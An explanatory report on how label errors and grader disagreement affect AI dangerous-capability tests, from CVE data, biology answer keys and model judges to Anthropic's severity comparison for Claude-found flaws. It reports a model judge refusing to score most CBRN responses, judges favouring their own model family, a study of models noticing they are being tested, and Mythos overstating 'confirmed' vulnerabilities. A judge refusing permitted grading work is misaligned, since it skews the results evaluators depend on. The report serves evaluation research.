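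AI developers now evaluate their leading models largely with tests that run whole programs. Wang, Shi and colleagues list the makers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models among CyberGym's users. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to the full sequence of finding, reproducing and fixing a flaw, with 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. Such tests can measure whether a model finds vulnerable code without anyone labelling each function.

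### Which label errors an execution check catches

The easiest error to catch is a database listing the wrong software versions as vulnerable, because the test's builders will find that their own attack or crashing input has no effect on them. They can then correct the version or drop the item. Dropping items may leave the finished test with too many well-documented flaws, since flaws with poor records are harder to reproduce.

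This process can miss wrong descriptions. For instance, a model given one of the two wrong HPE Data Protector descriptions might spend all its time on an attack that can't work. The check would correctly record a failure, but nothing in the result would show that the description caused it. The zero-day version of CVE-Bench avoids this problem.

Weakness types affect an evaluation if its builders use them to select items or to report which kinds of flaw a model handles best. Nong and colleagues' tool and the NVD often assigned different types, so a breakdown by CWE type could change considerably with a different labeller. CVE-Bench instead groups its attacks by outcome, and CyberGym groups its flaws by crash type, both of which a program detects.

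An execution check can prove, through a successful attack, that a flaw is exploitable in the test environment. It can't correct the flaw's severity score, because an analyst still has to judge how much access the attacker needed and how serious the damage would be elsewhere.

Wrong severity scores have little effect on comparisons between models. If one model solves 30 of the 40 items in CVE-Bench and another solves 15, the first did better on those items even if their severity scores are wrong. Wrong scores matter much more for capability thresholds. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model can exploit "most critical vulnerabilities", the threshold depends on which vulnerabilities count as critical, and analysts disagree about that. If the threshold refers to running unauthorised code on a stated set of programs, the developer can check it without severity scores.

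## How dangerous-capability items are graded, and how far graders agree

An execution check works only if success produces something a program can detect, such as a captured secret. Most biology and chemistry items produce nothing like this because they ask for knowledge or advice, and nobody can safely test advice on making a weapon by following it. Evaluators therefore compare the model's answer with an answer key, ask experts to score it against a rubric, or have another model score it.

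### Answer keys

Many biology tests are multiple-choice, including five of the eight used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI models help people with little biology background.

One of the five, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory problems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A question can have several correct options, and the model has to pick all of them.

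Changing that rule changes the results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI tested its o3 model on an easier version, in which the model picks a single option. On that version, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later gave both models the standard version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version showed little or none of this difference, although the two versions also had slightly different questions.

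The all-or-nothing rule makes human scores hard to interpret too. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has the same format, a score of 31% beats the median expert biologist, even though the experts answered questions chosen for their own specialities. Every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* scored between 48% and 61%. The experts may have scored low because they lacked the knowledge, disagreed with the answer key or lost marks to the format. Somebody who judges each of five options correctly 80% of the time would get only about 33% of questions completely right (0.8⁵). The same arithmetic makes whole CVSS vectors match less often than single ratings.

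Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the key is wrong, the mistakes could account for up to a tenth of the marks lost by a model that scores 50%, but up to half of those lost by a model that scores 90%. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions for AI models, suggest that an answer key can contain many mistakes. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, in which researchers judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically meaningless. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depends on the number of load cycles assumed. The key uses ten million, but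 one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that uses it is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites this estimate, presents a corrected version of the exam but still leaves some questions in a "disputed" set. Few of the exam's questions concern weapons, and its error rate may not apply to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). But experts wrote the answers for both tests, and other experts rejected a sizeable share of those in HLE.

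Errors in an answer key can make a capable model look safe. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical test on which a score below 60% would count as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose 16% of the key is wrong, and a model knows the correct answer to 70% of the questions but never gives one of the key's wrong answers. It would score 0.84 × 70%, or about 59%, and its developer would rule the capability out.

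### Experts with a rubric

A typical rubric for open-ended questions might award a point for each correctly described step of a laboratory procedure. McCaslin and colleagues describe several ways that grading with a rubric can go wrong. Graders reject good answers if the rubric is too rigid, for instance because the answers use different units, and reward answers that only sound right if it is too loose. They may also read the instructions differently or disagree about borderline answers. With only one or two graders, one person's habits can shift the result, and graders in a hurry become careless.

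Evaluators also need a way to settle disagreements, such as averaging the scores, taking a majority vote or asking the graders to talk it through. A majority vote can overrule the one expert who noticed a problem. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, three graders discuss each disputed answer and exclude it if they can't agree, which removes 7% of the answers. Excluding disputed answers makes the remaining grades look more reliable, but it may also remove the most important cases, such as an unusual method that only one grader recognised as workable.

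### Model judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model judge. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), for example, describes using another model to judge whether Grok 4 correctly refused each of thousands of harmful requests. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that a model judge can match human experts in applying a biology rubric. The strongest of the 11 models graded were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the finding may not hold for current models, whose answers are longer and more sophisticated.

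A language model used as a judge can give the same answer a different score on a second reading. Taking the median of several scores reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct a judge's bias toward answers from its own model family.

A model judge may also refuse to score dangerous content. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compared two model judges with human raters. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses, including 10 of the 15 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Its kappa with the human raters in that category was a perfect 1.00, but only on the five responses it scored, which were probably the less alarming ones.

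### Three experts and a model judge

The most detailed recent comparison of experts with a model judge comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological requests, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the main judge. Three experts in chemical and biological safety then independently scored some of the same material, on sheets that didn't show which model had produced each text or the judge's score.

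The experts scored 50 defence transcripts (conversations in which a model faces hazardous requests) and 50 harm responses (single answers to technical questions that the model did not refuse). They gave each text four marks, each out of 25, for a total out of 100, and a verdict of safe, borderline or unsafe. A high total means safe behaviour in a defence transcript but dangerous content in a harm response.

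| | Defence transcripts | Harm responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Between the experts** | | |
| ICC | 0.912 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.853 (0.76 to 0.90) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.800 (0.68 to 0.85) | 0.817 (0.69 to 0.89) |
| Kappa on verdicts | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Each expert's average score | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| **Between the judge and the experts** | | |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
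| Judge's average minus the experts' | +23.8 | +18.4 |
| Rank correlation | 0.777 (0.62 to 0.88) | 0.627 (0.38 to 0.79) |
| ICC | 0.508 | 0.506 |
| Kappa on verdicts | 0.52 | No verdict from the judge |

(The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Rank correlation measures whether two graders put the items in the same order, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.)

The experts agreed closely, but one gave consistently lower scores. This expert marked in steps of five and never gave a harm response full marks on any component. Jin and colleagues call the expert "stricter", which is slightly misleading because the two scales run in opposite directions. The expert's lower scores meant that the models' behaviour in the transcripts was less safe than the other two judged it to be, but also that the content of the harm responses was less dangerous. Stretching the expert's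 harm marks to cover the full scale raised the ICC from 0.853 to 0.907, so part of the disagreement came from how the expert used the scale.

The experts agreed least (alpha = 0.535) on "innovation", which measures how far a response goes beyond publicly documented information. One expert's average was 9.8 out of 25, while the other two averaged 4.4 and 4.1. This disagreement is troubling because a model that only repeats public information adds much less danger than one that improves on it.

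The judge gave higher scores than the experts on both scales. It therefore made the models' behaviour look safer than the experts thought it was, and the content of their answers look more dangerous. The size of the gap depended on the experts' majority verdict:

| Experts' verdict | Median gap, defence transcripts | Median gap, harm responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
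| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The two columns move in opposite directions, but a judge that gives nearly everything a high score could produce both trends. Its scores would be close to the experts' only when a high score is deserved, which means for safe transcripts and dangerous responses. Whatever the cause, the judge was most wrong about the transcripts in which a model had behaved worst. When Jin and colleagues grouped the transcripts by the judge's own verdict, the gap also widened with severity, from 17 points for transcripts labeled safe to 31 for borderline and 40 for unsafe.

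Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. The ranking is much more consistent across judges for defence than for harm. When five other model judges rescored part of the material, their combined ranking of the 12 models correlated with the main judge's at 0.988 on defence but only 0.776 on harm. GPT-4o-mini scored responses from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other judges did, and responses from other families 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. A bias of that size could easily reorder the models, because their average harm scores all lie within 8.6 points of each other.

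Agreement between model judges does not show that their grades are correct. On individual defence transcripts, four of the five other judges had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.85 with the main judge, slightly above the main judge's correlation with the experts. GPT-4o-mini is a small and dated model, and a newer judge might agree more closely with the experts, but confirming that would require another comparison with experts.

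### How a high ICC and a large offset can coexist

The ICC of 0.91 measures how closely the experts agree with each other, while the offset of 23.8 points measures how far the judge is from the experts' average. If three experts give a transcript 40, 42 and 44 and the judge gives it 66, the experts agree closely, but the judge is 24 points above their average. A judge that scored every transcript exactly 24 points above the experts' average would still have a perfect rank correlation with that average, because the transcripts would stay in the same order.

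The ICC between the experts stayed high even though one of them scored the transcripts about 11 points lower than the others. This version of the ICC counts constant differences between experts as disagreement, but measures them relative to the differences between transcripts. The variance of the three experts' average scores is about 43. Suppose the transcripts' true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and so a variance of 900. If the experts agreed in every other respect, the ICC would be 900 / (900 + 43), or 0.95.

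The offset has a much larger effect on the ICC between the judge and the experts, which is only 0.508 for the transcripts. The published figures make it possible to estimate how much of this disagreement comes from the offset:

- A constant gap of 23.8 points between two labellers adds 23.8² / 2, or about 283, to the labeller variance.
- Jin and colleagues estimate that 95% of the gaps on individual transcripts lie between −28 and +75. That implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, which adds roughly another 345.

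The judge's scores are too high on average, and subtracting 23.8 from each would correct only that average error, raising the ICC to about 0.65. The same calculation for harm responses gives about 0.70. Subtracting a constant is not enough to correct the scores because the amount by which they are too high varies widely.

The experts' ICC also doesn't show that biosecurity experts grade more consistently than the vulnerability analysts in Wunder and colleagues' survey, because the 50 transcripts ranged from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, while the flaws in the survey were fairly similar in severity.

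### Agreement in other AI safety tests

Very few published figures show how far human graders agree on cyber-offence items, partly because evaluators often grade these items with execution checks. Jin and colleagues also ran a small cyber-offence pilot, but their three experts scored only chemical and biological material.

Emmerson and colleagues report rater agreement on cyber offence for only 25 responses. Two human raters, whose qualifications the paper doesn't state, scored the responses without seeing each other's scores or the judges', and their kappa was 0.78. If they had used two labels equally often, a kappa of 0.78 would mean about three disagreements, and one more would lower it by 0.08. They were deciding whether a model had responded safely, which is easier than deciding whether its attack would work.

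For a comparison outside weapons and hacking, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, asked two product-operations professionals to label actions by AI agents that operate phones as safe, unsafe or a failure to do anything useful. The two professionals agreed on 86% of 158 representative actions and 85% of 40 borderline ones.

| Source | What the graders labelled | Graders | Items | Kappa |
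|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Defence transcripts | Three chemical and biological safety experts | 50 | 0.71 |
| Jin and colleagues | Harm responses | The same three experts | 50 | 0.68 |
| Emmerson and colleagues | Responses on CBRN risks | Two raters, qualifications not stated | 15 | 0.84 |
| Emmerson and colleagues | Responses on cyber offence | Two raters, qualifications not stated | 25 | 0.78 |
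| Tang and colleagues | Phone actions, representative | Two product-operations professionals | 158 | 0.78 |
| Tang and colleagues | Phone actions, borderline | The same two professionals | 40 | 0.75 |

The specialists in chemical and biological safety had slightly lower kappas than the people labelling phone actions. The difference is too small, and the material too different, to say much about the graders, but nothing in the figures suggests that specialist knowledge makes people agree more often. The highest kappa in the table also comes from the smallest sample.

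Agreement between people and model judges can be equally high when the question is simple. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to detect whether a model had mentioned that it might be in a test. Blind grading by hand matched the judge on 90% of 40 transcripts (kappa 0.80). The task requires careful reading, but not knowledge of whether a dangerous procedure would work.

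Laboratory trials can avoid much of this judgement by measuring what people achieve. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, using non-pathogenic materials. Graders had little to disagree about, because instruments measured most of the results and staff who didn't know which group a sample came from compared them with set thresholds.

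Much of the judgement went into setting the thresholds. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, the researchers lowered the required virus yield to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little material to reach it. The comparison between the groups also depends on what is counted. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, but the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

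Hong and colleagues chose the AI models for their scores on biology tests, including the VCT. The models did well against an answer key but didn't clearly increase what novices could complete. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### What developers disclose about grading

Readers of a company's safety report can judge its test scores only if they know how the tests were graded. The STREAM standard (McCaslin et al., August 2025) gives partial credit for each disclosure that meets a minimum level and full credit for each that also meets further requirements.

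| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or rubric | Who developed it, with their qualifications or affiliation | How anyone checked it and handled ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Their qualifications and affiliations | How many there were and how the evaluators recruited them |
| Human grading process | The instructions, and whether the grading was blind | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
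| Agreement between human graders | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, such as kappa or alpha |
| Model judge | The underlying model | Any modifications to it |
| Judge's grading process | The rubric and instructions | An example prompt, and how the evaluators combined repeated scores |
| Judge's agreement with others | Whether anyone compared it with experts or another judge | A statistic and the share of items compared, or a reason for not checking |

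The standard's requirements for human graders and model judges don't apply to multiple-choice tests, and they are fairly easy to meet. A company can earn partial credit by stating that agreement was high, without giving a number. It can earn full credit for a model judge that nobody checked if it briefly explains why. McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to measure the quality of reporting, so a poor test can score well if the report describes it fully.

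The choice of statistic is a more serious gap. STREAM accepts a rank correlation as evidence that a judge agrees with experts, and its model answer reports one of about 0.8. The judge in *FUSE* had a correlation of 0.78 on defence transcripts but scored them 23.8 points too high. A company could therefore fully satisfy this requirement without revealing an offset large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold. Reporting the average difference as well would take almost no extra work once the experts had finished scoring.

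Evidence on compliance with STREAM is limited. Reed and colleagues assessed three company reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. They counted how many applicable STREAM criteria each report met at least partially. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. These totals cover every kind of disclosure, including how the companies ran the tests, so they don't measure openness about grading alone.

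Some of the gaps make the scores harder to interpret. None of the three reports included an example question, even though Anthropic's relied partly on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Google DeepMind's report gave no human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison on the VCT is uneven, however, because the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

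All three reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether companies have followed it. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, does include some of the information the standard requires. It describes who wrote and checked the virology and pathogen questions, and warns that the human comparison score comes from experts who answered only the questions in their own fields.

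## A direct comparison: severity grades for vulnerabilities found by Claude

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for unknown flaws in open-source software. Claude grades the severity of each flaw it finds, and human experts at an outside security firm then grade some of the same flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a comparison of the two sets of grades on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard.

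Six firms work on these reviews under contract to Anthropic. A firm tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is a real bug, grades its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. On 2 November 2026, the comparison covered 1,868 findings:

| Claude's grade | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
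| **High** | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| **Medium** | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| **Low** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| **Total** | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Anthropic publishes the counts and reports 88.0% exact agreement and 97.9% agreement within one band. The totals and all other agreement figures below for these 1,868 findings are calculated from those counts.

### Agreement overall, and on "critical"

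Claude graded 60% of the findings High and the firms graded 65% High, so both would choose that grade about 40% of the time by chance. Chance agreement across all four grades is 45.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.78.

Giving partial credit for close grades barely changes the result, because 17 of the disagreements are between critical and low, the two ends of the scale. With evenly spaced bands, kappa is 0.77.

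Agreement is much lower for the most serious grade. The firms agreed with 96% of Claude's high grades and 91% of its medium ones, but only 56% of its critical ones (170 of 302). Claude rated 170 of the 189 flaws that the firms considered critical as critical too, but its total count of critical vulnerabilities was 60% higher than theirs.

Reducing the table to "critical or not" shows how a summary can hide this problem:

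| | Firm: critical | Firm: not critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude: critical** | 170 | 132 |
| **Claude: not critical** | 19 | 1,547 |

Raw agreement rises from 88% to 92%, but kappa falls from 0.78 to about 0.65. Most findings are clearly not critical, so two graders would agree on 77% of them by chance.

Claude gave the higher grade in 169 of the 225 disagreements, but 132 of those 169 were findings it called critical. In the other 93 disagreements, the firms gave the higher grade 56 times and Claude 37 times. The firms raised 33 of Claude's medium grades to high and lowered only 23 of its high grades to medium. The disagreements therefore don't show a general tendency to exaggerate, and lowering all of Claude's grades would make many of them worse.

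The firms downgraded 8 critical findings to medium and 14 to low. If they were only a little stricter, more of these findings should have become medium than low. Perhaps they found that some of these attacks had a precondition that made them nearly useless, which would drop the grade straight to low.

### Did the firms see Claude's grade first?

A firm that knows Claude's grade may move its own grade closer to it, or accept Claude's without much thought. The same may happen in CVE records, where CNAs and the NVD disagree less often when the NVD has scored first.

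Anthropic does not state whether the firms could see Claude's severity grades when they assigned their own. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude's grade is recorded before any outside review, and the firm grades the finding during triage and may revise its grade later. Claude therefore could not have copied the firm's grade, but the firm could have copied Claude's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that reviewers reproduce each issue and then "re-assess" its severity, which suggests that they started from an existing grade.

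A few findings have a severity grade in their titles. One, for the chat program Rocket.Chat, begins "Critical vulnerability (cvss 9.8)". If Claude wrote that title, the firm probably saw it before grading the finding, but someone could have added it after triage.

The effect could be large. Suppose the firms accepted Claude's grade for half the findings and judged the other half independently. Overall agreement would be 88% even if they agreed with Claude on only 76% of the independent half. Kappa for that half would be about 0.56, instead of 0.78, if its mix of grades were the same as in the full set.

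Anthropic also doesn't report how often two of the firms give the same finding the same grade, so we can't tell whether 88% is better or worse than the agreement rate between human experts. Pairs of analysts in Wunder and colleagues' survey agreed on the severity band only 41% of the time, but they worked from a few sentences about flaws chosen to be contentious, whereas the firms had a detailed report and had reproduced the flaw.

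### Which findings reach the table

Claude had generated 37,966 candidates by November, and the firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The 1,868 findings in the comparison come only from reviewed findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report. Anthropic says it prioritises critical and high-severity flaws for reporting.

The May progress report shows how much this selection may matter. It covers 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and that the firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed:

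| Findings that Claude rated high or critical | May report | November table |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judged it invalid | 165 | Not included |
| Valid, but medium or low | 493 | 57 |
| Valid, and high or critical | 1,094 | 1,373 |
| Share of valid findings that stayed high or critical | 69% | 96% |

By May, reviewers had already moved 493 valid findings out of the top two bands. The November table contains only 57 such cases, so at least 436 downgrades are missing from it unless reviewers later changed their minds. Because each downgrade was a disagreement with Claude, exact agreement on the valid findings in the May report was at most 69%, compared with 87% in the November table's rows for the same two bands.

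Anthropic may have put off reporting flaws once a firm had downgraded them, which would keep them off the ledger. That can't be the whole explanation, because the table includes 367 findings that Claude and the firms both rated medium. Anthropic has also withdrawn some findings and marked many others as duplicates. Whatever the reason, the 88% agreement rate covers only findings that reached the ledger, and agreement across everything the firms reviewed was probably lower.

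Selection might also explain why the firms seem to raise so many medium grades. If Anthropic is more likely to report a flaw when the firm grades it higher, upgraded flaws will be overrepresented among those reported.

### Why the firms grade lower, and what maintainers think

The firms' grade is only a reference label. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific severity rules, which maintainers often have and Claude can't see when it assigns a grade. The firms take these rules into account, so their grades tend to be lower. If this explanation is right, many of the disagreements come from missing information and different rules, and Claude may have graded correctly given the information it had.

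Two cases fit this explanation. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports an analysis by Echo, a software supply chain company. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows, as critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 (low) because the attacker must already control an area of the system that holds a privileged internal credential. Claude also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical, while the outside firm rated it high and MinIO's maintainers rated it medium. The attacker needs a login token for the system's most powerful account and gains only the ability to read data. Both disputes resemble the one over the Webmin flaw, where the score depended on how much access the attacker must already have.

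Maintainers disagree with Claude much more than the firms do. Echo compared Claude's grades for 27 findings that had CVE identifiers with those of maintainers and independent CVSS scorers. The grades matched for only 13 findings, and Claude's grade was higher for 13 of the other 14. Only one of Claude's eight critical ratings matched.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap in September. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In the November table, Claude rated 77% of findings high or critical and the firms rated 76%. The two results cover different findings, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the firms' grades are much closer to Claude's than to the maintainers'.

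That may be because the firms saw Claude's grade, or because maintainers know their own software better. Maintainers also have a reason to play down flaws in their own work. Anthropic says in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that it will generally defer to maintainers when it disagrees with them about severity. If the maintainers' grades were used as the reference labels, Claude's accuracy would look considerably worse.

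The published data isn't enough to tell who is right. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, had already complained in June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that the ledger omits CVSS vectors. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a dispute is about the login requirement or the damage, or even whether all three sources used CVSS. Vectors would probably also show more disagreement than severity bands do.

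### The first 198 reports

Anthropic first published an agreement figure on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. The contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity grade on 89% of the reports and were within one level on 98%. The researchers wrote that if the rest of the findings were similar, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

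These percentages are almost the same as November's, but Carlini and colleagues published no table, so nobody can calculate a kappa from them. They also said that Anthropic sent its highest-severity bugs to the human reviewers. If nearly all 198 reports were high or critical, reviewers had few plausible grades to choose from, and much of the agreement could be chance.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. The main weakness was that the sample wasn't random, rather than its size. A random sample of 198 would have put the true figure within about 4 percentage points of 89%, which is precise enough for a rough forecast. The May report supports the concern. Claude had by then rated 6,202 findings high or critical, and Anthropic expected only about 3,900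 to keep such a grade after review.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and David Lie raised a different objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They called the 89% "impressive, but incomplete" because Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. They pointed to research on similar models, which found that AI able to detect nearly every real bug also reports plausible flaws in code that developers have already fixed. A severity comparison can't reveal these false positives, because it has no category for "not a vulnerability". In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* still described Anthropic's refusal to release details as a big problem.

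### How many findings are real

Anthropic has since published part of what Schneier and Lie asked for. In May, the firms had reviewed 1,900 findings and judged 90.8% of them valid. By 26 August, they had judged 4,576 of 5,008 valid, or 91.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November, they had judged 6,009 of 6,376 valid, or 94.2%.

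The latest rise in the share of valid findings can't come from better findings alone. Between August and November, reviewed findings grew by 1,368, but valid ones grew by 1,433. Even if every additional finding had been valid, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. At least 65 findings that the firms had rejected by August must since have been relabeled valid or dropped from the count. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic attributes falls in three other totals to duplicates and withdrawn findings, but does not mention this change.

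"Valid" is also a generous category that includes real bugs somebody had already reported, and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms sometimes make mistakes, and calls the number of patches a more reliable but slow measure. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them by November.

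Maintainers may reject most of the vulnerabilities that a model labels "confirmed", as happened with curl. In a May 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se, Daniel Stenberg described a Mythos scan of curl's code that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. It classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives, because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. Stenberg's account doesn't mention any outside firm checking the five findings, and curl is among the most heavily tested programs of its kind, so one in five is a poor guide to the model's accuracy elsewhere.

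The 94.2% also can't be used to answer Schneier and Lie's question about unfiltered output. In the process Carlini and colleagues described, a second Mythos Preview agent checked whether each bug was "real and interesting" before any human saw it, and Anthropic then chose which findings to send out. The firms have not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates, 83% of the total.

Most reports now reach maintainers without a firm's review. Of the 5,087 reported findings, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, some because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends Claude's reports to participating projects before any person has reviewed them. For these findings, the maintainer is the first person to judge whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.

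## Correcting for label noise

People who know roughly how often their labels are wrong can try to correct for those errors. Most of the methods below correct an overall figure, such as the share of answers counted as successes, and leave the individual labels unchanged. That may be enough for a test score, but a company deciding whether to patch a flaw needs the right label for that flaw. Most of the methods also rely on reference labels, and any mistakes in those labels carry over into the corrected figure.

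### Auditing a sample

The simplest way to start is to relabel a sample and check how many labels stay the same. NIST has done this with CNAs' severity scores. *Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process (CVMAP) for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs)* (Byers, Waltermire and Turner, 2020) describes the programme. It aims to make scoring more consistent and reduce the workload of NIST's analysts as the number of CVEs grows, according to NVD's *Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process (CVMAP)* (2022).

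NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* describes how, after NIST's analysts have done their own scoring, a program compares their ratings with the CNA's for the last 40 CVEs that the CNA scored or updated. Each CVE has eight metrics, so there are 320 comparisons. A CNA with fewer than 224 matches (70%) is at the lowest trust level, Reference. One with 224 to 303 matches is a Contributor, and one with 304 (95%) or more is a Provider. The NVD treats a Provider's scores as equal to its own and may review as few as one in ten of them, according to NVD's *Understanding Acceptance Levels*.

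GitHub had published 7,389 CVEs by 6 September 2025. The NVD's audit report from that day, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2025), compared 40 of GitHub's CVSS vectors with the NVD's. Each vector has eight metrics, and 245 of the 320 ratings matched (76.6%), which gave GitHub the rank of Contributor. Only 5 of the 40 vectors matched on all eight metrics. Even an organization with the higher rank of Provider could have 16 mismatched ratings, and if each were in a different vector, 40% of its vectors would differ from the NVD's.

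Forty CVEs is a small but usable sample. If NIST had drawn them at random, the 95% confidence interval for GitHub's match rate would run from about 71% to 82%. A CNA whose true rate was near 70% could easily fall above or below the threshold by chance. But the last 40 CVEs are not a random sample, and some may concern closely related flaws. For example, CVE-2024-35181 and CVE-2024-35182 have identical ratings from GitHub and identical corrections from NIST, so the second adds little information.

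Using NIST as the reference matters more than the sample size. NIST gives a reason for every mismatch, and in about two-thirds of them the reason is that its analyst did not find something. At least 11 times, GitHub rated Attack Complexity High and NIST rated it Low because NIST's analyst had identified no obstacle such as a race condition (which makes an attack depend on exact timing). GitHub may have learned about such obstacles from the software's maintainers. In one case NIST chose Network for Attack Vector "due to lack of available Information for NVD Analyst". A CNA can therefore raise its match rate either by publishing more of what it knows or by assuming the worst, as NIST tends to.

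The audits now have less data. The NVD suspended demotions because its own work was delayed. NIST still adds second scores, but it tends to add them to ratings that somebody doubted, so an audit based on them would make CNAs look worse than they are.

An audit of this kind assigns a trust level but does not correct any errors. AI evaluators could adapt it by having experts regrade a random sample of a model judge's decisions. They would need around 140 items to estimate an agreement rate of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. They would also need to count the judge's mistakes on successes and failures separately, because the next method depends on both counts.

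### Correcting for known error rates

Rogan and Gladen proposed their correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a test misses some sick people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of real failures that the grader clears. The observed success rate mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

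Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 each grades 800 answers, of which 100 are real successes. It flags 90 of the 100 successes and 70 of the 700 failures, so the measured success rate is 160 out of 800, or 20%. The formula corrects this to (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 12.5%, which is the true rate.

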